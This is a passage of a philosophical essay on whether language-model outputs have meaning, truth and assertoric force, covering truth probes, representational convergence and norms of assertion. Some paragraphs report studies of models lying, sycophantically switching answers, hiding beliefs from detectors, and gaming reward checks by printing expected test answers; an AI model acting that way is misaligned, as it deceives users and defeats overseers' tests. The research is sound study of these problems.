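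The proposal handles one version of the Peano case well. If the company's model has had no training in truthfulness, its training history may give no reason to call the sentence an error, but the company's purpose does. But suppose a novelist uses the same model to write lines for a confused student. The model does its job when it produces "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", yet the sentence is still false. So the purpose seems to determine whether the output is a failure, and something else determines what it means.

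The paper also argues that researchers who study the insides of models want to explain how components serve the model's present uses, not what training once selected. They often do, but they also want to find components that interfere with those uses. Suppose preference training has strengthened a state that tracks what the user would like to hear, and this state makes factual answers worse. On the paper's account, the state has no function relative to answering factual questions, because it doesn't help with them, and so it represents nothing. On an account based on training, it can represent what the user would like to hear, which is what a researcher would want to know.

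The two accounts give people different roles in determining content. If present purposes fix a state's function, its content depends constitutively on human intentions. If training fixes the function, people matter only to the extent that they took part in the training, so training without human judges could in principle produce content too.

### The best interpretation

Davidson's interpreters worked out what a speaker meant by assuming that she was right about most things. Interpretationists go further and hold that a system's states mean whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to them. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers aim for *propositional interpretability*, which means describing a model by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Peano proved a theorem or thinking it improbable. Ideally, researchers would log these attitudes as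 they changed. They could pursue this without deciding whether interpretation creates the content or only discovers it.

If the best interpretation is the one that makes the most sentences true, Luke's "Peano" should stand for Gödel, which is wrong. This principle works better for a model, which produces many other sentences about Peano's life and work that are true only if the name stands for Peano. But if the model's data contained only one line about some obscure mathematician, and that line were false, the principle would again assign the name to whoever the line was true of.

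According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever rely on a different principle, that the best interpretation is the one we can expect to benefit our knowledge most. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this as advice to readers. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, the user learns more by taking "bat" to mean the animal. But they don't see why the principle should also determine what the output *in fact* means. The Peano sentence supports their doubt. A reader who took "Peano" to mean Gödel would gain a true belief instead of a false one, but a teacher who read essays this way could never mark that mistake.

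The principle also makes content depend constitutively on human interests, because it selects interpretations by how they would benefit us. An interpretationist could avoid this by choosing the interpretation that best explains the model's behaviour. People would then need their own practice to find that interpretation, which is evidential dependence, but it wouldn't follow that their practice made it the best one.

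### Meaning on loan

Many critics think that the meaning in a model's sentences isn't the model's own. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages passing through it. The octopus has never seen anything the islanders write about, and Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this argument is mainly about what a system can learn, while their own question is whether its words refer. The octopus might know nothing about Peano and still send a message about him, much as Luke does.

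Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's output has only *ersatz* meaning. On their view, a reader who finds the ants' trail automatically reads it as English by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. She does the same with a model's output and may learn something true from it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested instead that a model's text derives its meaning from its sources, somewhat as a photocopy of a book does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy has meaning because the copier preserves what an author wrote and meant. The comparison with a photocopy is strained for the Peano sentence if no author in the training data wrote it.

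They also propose a test. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had used a language with the same sentences but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, training would produce the same network and the same outputs, so the outputs can't be sensitive to meaning. This shows that the statistics alone don't fix what the words mean, but Putnam's two planets already showed that nothing inside a *speaker* fixes what "water" means either. A defender of inheritance can say that the words of a network trained on the other language would mean whatever its speakers meant.

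Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models don't solve the problem of connecting symbols with the world but circumvent it, by using content that people have already connected. They make this precise by comparing two sets of propositions for each situation *h* in which someone has a question:

- P_human(*h*) contains the propositions that an idealised person could draw from reliable human sources.
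- P_AI(*h*) contains the propositions that a human interpreter would read into the model's output.

The model is *sound* in that situation if P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*), meaning that everything in its answer is also in the human set. Anything in the answer that falls outside the human set is a hallucination. If people in different situations could send the same prompt, the safe answer contains only propositions in all of their human sets.

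Floridi and colleagues distinguish soundness from truth. They treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which is true if the actual world belongs to the set. Soundness is closer to warrant, because it concerns what the available sources support. If every otherwise reliable source had credited Peano with the proof, the model's sentence crediting him would be sound but false. If a model wrote that Gödel proved the theorem while the sources credited Peano, it would be hallucinating a truth. So even in a theory that makes human content the benchmark for models, whether the benchmark is correct depends on the world.

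In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives current practice a larger role. He says a causal theory of content must explain how the connection with the world survives statistical training instead of "washing out". In his view, people's uptake, correction and reliance *constitute* the content of symbols, and causes only constrain the practice. Maps and inscriptions have no intentions, but they count as accurate or inaccurate because of how people use them.

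It makes little difference to the Peano sentence whether its meaning comes from the model, its sources or its readers. As long as "Peano" refers to Peano and "proved" means proved, what happened in 1931 makes the sentence false. The source of meaning matters more for text that nobody reads. Suppose one model sends the sentence to another, which uses it in a calculation and deletes it. On the inheritance view, the message was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it had no meaning, not even one supplied by a reader.

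### Content from automatic checks

If selection can give a state its content, a program that checks results might do the selecting without interpreting any text as English. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 study in which an agent explored a three-dimensional virtual room. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received text such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent earned a reward for obeying an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The reward depended on which object the agent picked up, not on a judge's opinion of its words. However, the designers had chosen the word and decided what counted as a dax.

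Verifiable rewards for programming could give a model's states content even where people have no word for it. Suppose a state in a model occurs when the program it is writing is about to read past the end of a list, and the model then adds a line that stops the program in time. The program passes its tests, so training strengthens the state. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state now represents that the list is about to run out. If it fails to occur when it should, the model has misrepresented the program, which will crash whether or not anyone is watching. The state's content would depend on how computers handle lists. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have "alien" contents of this sort, which track features that matter for reward but don't match human concepts.

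A model trained on a million programs may already have had the state before it received any rewards. In that case the state came from people's writing, and the rewards only helped it persist. That origin wouldn't make the state's accuracy depend on human usage.

It is harder to say which condition the rewards selected the state to track. If no test used a list of more than ten thousand items, the record fits both "the list is about to run out" and "the list is about to run out and has at most ten thousand items". This is the quus problem again. A defender can reply that the extra clause does nothing to explain why the programs passed, but that doesn't rule out every rival condition. A model might learn to pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. The rewards would then select states that track the tests, although the people who wrote the tests cared about whether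 the program worked. Automatic checks can therefore make content independent of human usage only by tying it to whatever the checks measure.

They also do little to give the sentence about Peano its truth conditions. No program can test by experiment what he did. A checker that rejects "Peano" and accepts "Gödel" compares strings with an answer key that people compiled from historical records, so the names on the key get their meaning from a chain of human use. The sentence's other half is more promising, since software can check a formal proof that arithmetic is incomplete. A model trained on such proofs might have states that represent formal statements correctly or incorrectly without relying on any judge's reading of English. But the formal proof doesn't contain the English word "incomplete". For the model's sentence to state the theorem, something must connect that word with the formal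 property, and so far the connection comes from mathematicians' use of the word.

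## Attempts to find truth inside a model without human labels

Anyone who labels the sentence about Peano as false relies on what mathematicians and historians have written. Researchers wouldn't need human labels if the model itself distinguished true sentences from false ones and they could read that distinction from its *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing a text. This is plausible because tracking truth may help a network predict text.

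Researchers look for such states with **probes**, small classifiers separate from the model that turn its activations into a number between 0 and 1. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into that range. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a sentence gets a higher number the further its activations lie in that direction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to scanning someone's brain while she considers a claim and working out from the scan alone whether she believes it.

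Researchers usually choose the weights using sentences that people have labelled true or false. This relies on human judgement, and it can't be done for questions nobody can answer.

### Searching for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. They worried that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their errors, and that a model trained to please raters will make errors the raters can't detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

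The search starts from a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it. One, x+, ends with the answer "Yes", and the other, x-, ends with "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. Finally, an algorithm looks for weights that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

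[p(x+) - (1 - p(x-))]² + min(p(x+), p(x-))²

Here p is the number the probe gives to a text. The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a probe unless it gives at least one of the texts a low number. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the first term is (0.9 - 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The total would be 0.25 if the probe gave 0.5 to both texts, and zero if it gave 1 to one and 0 to the other.

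Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A probe could apparently find the right answer in a model's activations even when the model's output was wrong.

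However, the loss is also 0.05 if the probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". The search divides the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better, which requires knowing the answers. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group, presumably because "A and B" is true only if both parts are. But this works only for someone who already knows what "and" means. If we swap true and false throughout a language, "and" behaves as "or" did, and the swapped assignment is just as consistent.

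### Why consistency is not enough

A bigger problem than the choice between two labellings is that any way of dividing the questions in two can satisfy the constraint perfectly, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two values always add up to one and express full confidence, so the probe's loss is zero, although it has nothing to do with truth.

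The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the search would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they took film reviews that the search had previously sorted well into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another, they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

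In a third, subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of short texts. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes gave the wrong answers that Alice would have given, though she had not yet said anything about those texts.

A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), explains that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the search finds the next most prominent difference, which need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues found that the search mostly agreed with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. The consistency requirement may therefore have contributed little even when the method worked.

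Adding more logical constraints, such as requiring the right relations between "A", "B" and "A or B", would exclude the probe that counts letters but still leave far too many candidates. Every complete description of a possible world obeys all the laws of logic, including a description of a world in which Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Consistency therefore isn't enough to identify which description is true of the actual world.

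Language models may well contain rival candidates of this kind, because internal states that track what an astrologer or a party's supporters believe make it easier to predict what they will write. Burns has suggested that there would be few such features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Even if the list were short, researchers would need a test other than consistency to choose among the candidates.

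### Truth directions found with labels

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labels and used only simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They took the direction of truth to be the difference between a model's average activations for the true statements and for the false ones. In the two larger Llama-2 models they tested, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate at judging translations of Spanish words, so the probes must detect something that arithmetic and vocabulary have in common.

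The higher probability of true sentences doesn't fully explain the result. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave the false completion "France" a higher probability than any other country, and among negated sentences about cities, truth and probability correlated at -0.63. On some datasets of this kind, probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

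Marks and Tegmark then added the truth direction to a model's activations while it processed a false translation, and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling the translation "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model favoured "TRUE" as strongly as it did for true statements. A direction from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the smaller model. But a direction from merely probable and improbable text scored 0.70, so a direction's ability to change a model's labels is only moderate evidence that it represents truth.

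Training these probes on human labels doesn't limit them to reproducing human opinion. People calibrated thermometers with melting ice and boiling water, which they could recognise without a thermometer, and then used them to measure temperatures that nobody could judge by touch. A probe calibrated on sentences that people can easily judge true or false might likewise classify harder ones correctly.

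Results on easy sentences don't show which property the probe has found. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", because the two coincide for every statement they used. A researcher could add popular misconceptions that experts have corrected, but then "accepted by experts" would fit the labels as well as "true" does. To separate those two, she would need cases where the experts are wrong, and she can't label them until somebody discovers the mistake.

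### When a state counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann had found a more basic failure in an earlier probe, which other researchers had trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly". The training set contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even if they had given the probe some practice on other negated sentences. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a state belief-like:

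- **Accuracy:** the beliefs that researchers read from the state are mostly true on questions where they would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs are roughly consistent, cover logical combinations of sentences and don't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the state works across different subjects.
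- **Use:** the model uses the state to determine its output in the way that a belief should guide behaviour.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. Combining them helps because they rule out different false candidates. The banana probe fails on accuracy, and the penguin probe fails on coherence. A state that carried information about truth but did not affect what the model wrote would fail on use.

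Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why a model succeeds, and they compare this requirement to Davidson's assumption that a speaker is right about most things. Testing for accuracy requires sentences whose truth or falsity people already know, which rules out ones like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Researchers use these known answers as evidence of which internal state represents the model's beliefs. Once they have identified that state, the beliefs it represents on other questions may differ from their own and may be correct.

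### How far the directions carry over

Negation now looks like a smaller obstacle than it did. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the trouble with negation came more from the models than from the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Bao and colleagues found that probes generalized well to simple logical variants of a sentence but less well to general question sets.

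Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by the probability that it gives a true statement a higher number than a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the order is exactly reversed. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored about 0 on negated sentences. These probes were probably measuring something like the association between Paris and France, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative sentences could separate true from false sentences of both kinds.

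Probes did worse on counting. Poulis and colleagues tested them on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations contained information about which statements were true, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Yet a probe trained on single operations averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

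In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. Probes trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

One case Ying and colleagues studied was sycophancy. They asked the model science and mathematics questions and took its answers as its true beliefs. They then asked again, adding a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the model may sometimes have changed its belief rather than hidden it, in which case a probe that found no lie would have been right.

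The other set told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user now expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe that still tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked honesty as they defined it should have scored close to 1. A score near 0.55 suggests that the instruction had disturbed whatever the probe was tracking.

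When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it worked well on all of them. They conclude that models contain both general directions and directions specific to a subject. They then pushed a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, along each kind of direction while it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, but the general direction reduced it. So the direction that best meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity did worse on their criterion of use than most of the specific directions, which aren't uniform. The effects were small, though, and the general direction may have mixed factual truth with sycophancy.

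Directions can also change within a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports tests of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. With no earlier conversation, the model answered 77.8 per cent of questions about chakras correctly. After a conversation about chakras, it got none right, though it still answered 95 per cent of general factual questions correctly. During some conversations, a probe's scores for factual and non-factual answers were reversed. Herrmann and Levinstein had left open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. A reversal could reflect a real change in belief, since people also revise their beliefs during conversations, but the probe can't be trusted without separate evidence of that change.

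In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also built 13 models with hidden beliefs, which he verified by reading their written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

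Even a perfect detector would only identify what a model believes, and those beliefs may be false. If a model had read the FDA's 2006 alert about taking triptans with certain antidepressants and nothing later, the detector might correctly identify its belief that the combination is dangerous. This would help people enforce Price's norm of sincerity, but they would still need patients' records to measure the risk.

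### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

A single model's beliefs may be mistaken, but if many models trained separately arrive at the same states, the likeliest explanation might be that they all learned about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging in this way as they improve. In their view, a photograph and its caption are two different representations of the same event. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their claim that networks are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality".

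To test the idea, researchers compare which items two networks represent as similar. Given a thousand captioned photographs, for example, they find each photograph's nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The more of the neighbouring captions that belong to the neighbouring photographs, the more aligned the two networks are. Huh and colleagues found more alignment among more capable models.

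Part of that trend came from how it was measured. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network with more activations in each layer can score higher by chance. Deeper networks have a further advantage when researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by calculating the scores the networks would get if the items were randomly mismatched. After the correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items mostly stopped rising with network size, while measures of shared neighbours kept rising. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the networks became more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

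It isn't settled whether networks are converging globally. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that they may be, because the correction itself can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best match among layers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), however, reports that language models were more alike before training than after it, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a measure of overall arrangement, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. The comparison shows that a high score needn't come from learning, but the similarity left after training could still have something to do with the world, since untrained networks could be alike for different reasons.

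The strength of convergence as evidence depends on how independent the networks are. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text. If most of that text credited Peano with Gödel's proof, the models would probably agree that the proof was Peano's, but their agreement would be no better evidence than agreement among twenty papers copied from one summary. Agreement between a language model and an image model is stronger evidence. If both place lemons closer to bananas than to plums, the colours of the fruit are a likely common cause. Although people choose what to photograph and write the captions, they don't determine the colour of lemons. This counts against Arai and Tsugawa's view that nothing connects a text-only model's states with the world.

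*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of similarity don't determine what a state represents, so convergence can't by itself establish that the networks represent a single reality. Suppose one network keeps all the true sentences in one group and all the false ones in another, and a second network has the same two groups but treats the false sentences as true and the true ones as false. Every distance between sentences could be identical, so the networks would be perfectly aligned by these measures while disagreeing about every sentence. The measures can't be used to determine which group is the true one, and the loss in contrast-consistent search has the same limitation.

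A better test would separate the sources of data. Researchers could train one network on text containing a systematic error about, for example, a metal's melting point, and another on laboratory measurements. If the first network's states came to resemble the second's on this point, shared data couldn't explain the resemblance. That would be good evidence that the networks had found the right melting point, though the laboratory's measurements might still be wrong.

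## Whether a model can assert and answer for what it says

A network's internal states could match a metal's melting point without anyone claiming anything. If the model then writes "Lead melts at 327 degrees Celsius", the sentence is true, but the model may or may not have *asserted* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as "the act of claiming that something is the case". An actor who speaks the same line on stage makes no claim about lead, and the audience couldn't accuse her of misleading them if it were false.

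Whether a model can assert matters more for warrant than for truth, since a false sentence is false whether or not anyone asserts it. Complaints like "you had no business saying that" and "take that back" are made against a speaker. If models can't assert, people must direct these complaints at someone else or drop them.

### Rules for asserting

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs before she may assert something. Timothy Williamson holds that she must know it. According to PhilPapers' *norms of assertion*, rival accounts require reasonable belief or simply truth. Others require only sincerity, so these rivals roughly match Price's three norms.

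Three cases show how these rules differ. In the first, the pharmacist believed a mistyped entry in a carefully kept database. In the second, another pharmacist guesses that two drugs interact, convinces herself of it and happens to be right. The third comes from *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Someone on a glass skywalk has evidence from inspections and repeated safe crossings, but she still expects the glass to give way, so she doesn't believe that the skywalk is safe, although in this example it is. The table shows whether each rule permits the speaker's claim.

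| Assert something only if | Mistyped entry | Lucky guess | Skywalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| you know it | No | No | No |
| you believe it | Yes | Yes | No |
| you have good grounds for it | Yes | No | Yes |
| it is true | No | Yes | Yes |

The rule about grounds is the closest to justificatory practice, because grounds are what a speaker offers when somebody challenges her. The rules also differ in what they require of a model. An output can comply with the truth rule even if the model has no mental states, but only something with beliefs can comply with the belief rule. The rule about grounds is harder to apply, because it requires the speaker to have the evidence and rely on it. Excellent evidence for a model's claim may exist in a medical journal without the model meeting that requirement.

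A rule can also sort actions into proper and improper without binding whatever performs them. Williamson compared the norm of assertion to the rules of a game. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili explain that moving two pieces of wood counts as castling only if the rules of chess are in force for the player. They find it hard to say what would put a norm of assertion in force. If speakers had collectively accepted one, philosophers should be able to say which, just as chess players can look up the rules of chess. If each speaker followed a private norm, people should misunderstand each other constantly, but they don't. In separate work, Marsili concludes that philosophers should stop calling the norm "constitutive".

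If a chess program castles out of check in a tournament, the move is illegal and the referee may award the game to the other side, but the people who entered the program bear the loss. People could likewise judge a model's outputs by a norm of assertion that binds only those who run the model. It would take a further argument to show that the norm binds the model itself.

### Recognising a rule

One might expect a rule to bind only speakers who have some grasp of it. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true but is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing the first half by asserting it, then denies that she believes it. So someone who sees the absurdity seems to understand what assertion requires.

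Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", covering 200 different facts. When the prompt said that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, nearly all the models accepted it less often than an ordinary sentence and more often than a contradiction, as people do. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says the full sentence. Average acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" changed by −4 and +10 points respectively, since "It's my turn" wasn't on the worksheet. The models apparently distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

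The researchers then asked the models what they could say in various situations and, separately, what situation a given speaker might be in. When asked to speak for someone who had evidence for a claim but believed it was false, the models would only deny the claim. But as listeners, the same models judged that such a speaker might say Moore's kind of sentence. Reasoning made these mismatches more frequent. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about certain sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

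This is good evidence that the models weren't working out what they would say in Robin's place, but it is weaker evidence about whether a norm binds them, because that doesn't depend only on how a speaker judges examples. A student who recognises Moore's example from a lecture may judge it by recalling the lecture, and she still shouldn't tell her friends things she doesn't believe. Similarly, motorists have to obey speed limits they have misunderstood.

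### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose that it is partly a matter of what other people can do to her. They set two conditions for being able to assert:

- **Descriptive function:** the system must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are.
- **Sanction:** the agents with which the system interacts must be able to sanction it.

A fuel gauge meets the first condition, because its needle is there to show the fuel level. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model trained only to predict text doesn't meet it. This is plausible, since training scores such a model the same way whether it is continuing a novel, a lie or a medical article. Further training for "correctness", or for "groundedness" (keeping answers faithful to sources), may give the outputs a descriptive function, much as natural selection gave the frog's brain activity the function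 of tracking flies.

Butlin and Viebahn base the second condition on their view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They hold that even the models with further training don't meet it, so these models can describe the world, as a fuel gauge does, but can't assert anything.

Retraining resembles a sanction but doesn't seem to be one. If users mark an answer as wrong and the developer uses their marks to make such answers rarer, the model's behaviour changes because of a fault, as a driver's might after a fine. The developer isn't one of the agents the model was talking to, but engineers could remove that difference by letting each user's mark adjust the network immediately. That would still seem more like adjusting a faulty scale than punishing someone. A fine works partly because drivers can foresee it and would rather keep their money. If retraining isn't a sanction because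 it lacks this feature, the condition requires a speaker to have something to lose, and the dispute becomes one about whether models have interests.

It isn't clear that every asserter has something to lose. A dying man who lies to his family about where he buried his savings has made an assertion, although he will die before they can find out. Butlin and Viebahn can allow for him, because they require only that others be *able* to sanction him, and his family could have left his bedside if they had caught the lie in time. A woman who doesn't care about comfort, freedom or anyone's opinion is a harder case, because she doesn't mind if other people refuse to believe her. If their refusal still counts as a sanction, then users sanction a model whenever they stop trusting it. If a sanction has to matter to whoever receives it, then she can't assert that a bridge is safe, which seems wrong.

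The sanction condition may be more plausible for communities than for individuals. People probably wouldn't keep taking each other's word if nobody could ever hold a speaker to account, but the practice can survive a few speakers who can't be held to account. A more worrying question is whether it could survive if such speakers produced most of what people read. Either way, sanctions could at most make assertion, rather than truth, depend constitutively on human practice.

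### Speaking on somebody's behalf

Butlin and Viebahn also consider *proxy assertion*, in which a person asserts something by means of an AI system, somewhat as a company does through a spokesman. The model needn't be able to assert, because the person or company makes the assertion and bears the sanctions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

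The airline was a suitable target for the complaint, but it is less clear that the airline had asserted what the chatbot wrote. On the belief rule, it would have been asserting a statement about fares that nobody at the company believed or had even read. The case makes more sense if asserting is a way of taking responsibility, because a company can take responsibility in advance for statements it hasn't seen. But many developers tell users to check everything their models write. When a developer disclaims an answer and the user only reads it, the model may not have asserted it on anyone's behalf.

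Some philosophers find proxy assertion unsatisfactory as a general account, and they are also dissatisfied with the view that users only pretend that chatbots assert things. They propose a middle category, *proto-assertion*, based on how children learn to assert things. Adults treat a toddler's "Dog gone!" as a claim and may correct it long before she can defend it. Her remark isn't a full assertion, but it is more than a noise caused by the dog's absence. A chatbot's output could have a similar status.

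The comparison with a toddler explains why both "it asserted that" and "it can't assert anything" sound wrong. But adults are lenient with a toddler partly because their corrections are turning her into someone they can hold to her word. A model in use may answer ten thousand people without changing. Calling its outputs proto-assertions leaves open whether anyone should treat the model as growing into a fuller role.

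### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, excludes models from assertion for a moral reason. He uses "assertion" to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word in a cooperative conversation. He argues that a cooperative speaker has *discursive respect* for her listener, meaning she is disposed to give the listener's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly. If a tourist wants to find platform 9, a respectful speaker tries to get the answer right for him.

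Almotahari says that anyone who receives such respect in a joint undertaking ought to return it, or he is "mooching" off his partner. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a model nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the model had no such respect for you, because otherwise you would have had to return it. He concludes that models can't be cooperative speakers and can't assert. He allows that people can learn from models, perhaps in the way they learn from a reliable clock or an animal's signal.

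The inference relies on the principle that anything that has discursive respect for others is owed it in return. Almotahari suggests that we owe this respect only to something we can harm by withholding it, for example by making it "feel small". But a system that can't be harmed might still reliably give a user's goal its proper weight. We would owe it no discursive respect because it can't be harmed, even though it hadn't neglected the goal. Almotahari anticipates an objection like this and replies that imposing an obligation on the listener is an essential part of discursive respect. This reply protects the principle but makes discursive respect less relevant to passing on knowledge. The tourist finds platform 9 because the speaker took care over her answer, and he would have found it even if he owed her no courtesy in return.

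Standing seems more important for apologies. According to *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a chatbot that had the beliefs needed for assertion might still lack the agency and social standing to apologise, as well as any genuinely first-person beliefs about what it had done. But a model could usefully withdraw a claim even if it couldn't apologise for it. For example, when the model wrote "I was wrong" to two users who had objected to opposite answers, the users needed to know which answer to stop relying on, but they didn't need its regret.

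The parties to this dispute may mean different things by "assertion". Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) distinguishes accounts that define assertion by the speaker's intentions about the hearer's mind from accounts that define it by a change in the social relation between speaker and hearer. Someone who thinks models can aim to inform but can't take responsibility could say that models assert on an account of the first kind but not on one of the second. Marsili's pluralism explains why intuitions conflict, but a patient who has followed a model's bad advice will still want to know whether anyone is responsible for it, whichever conception the advice satisfied.

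### The charge of bullshit

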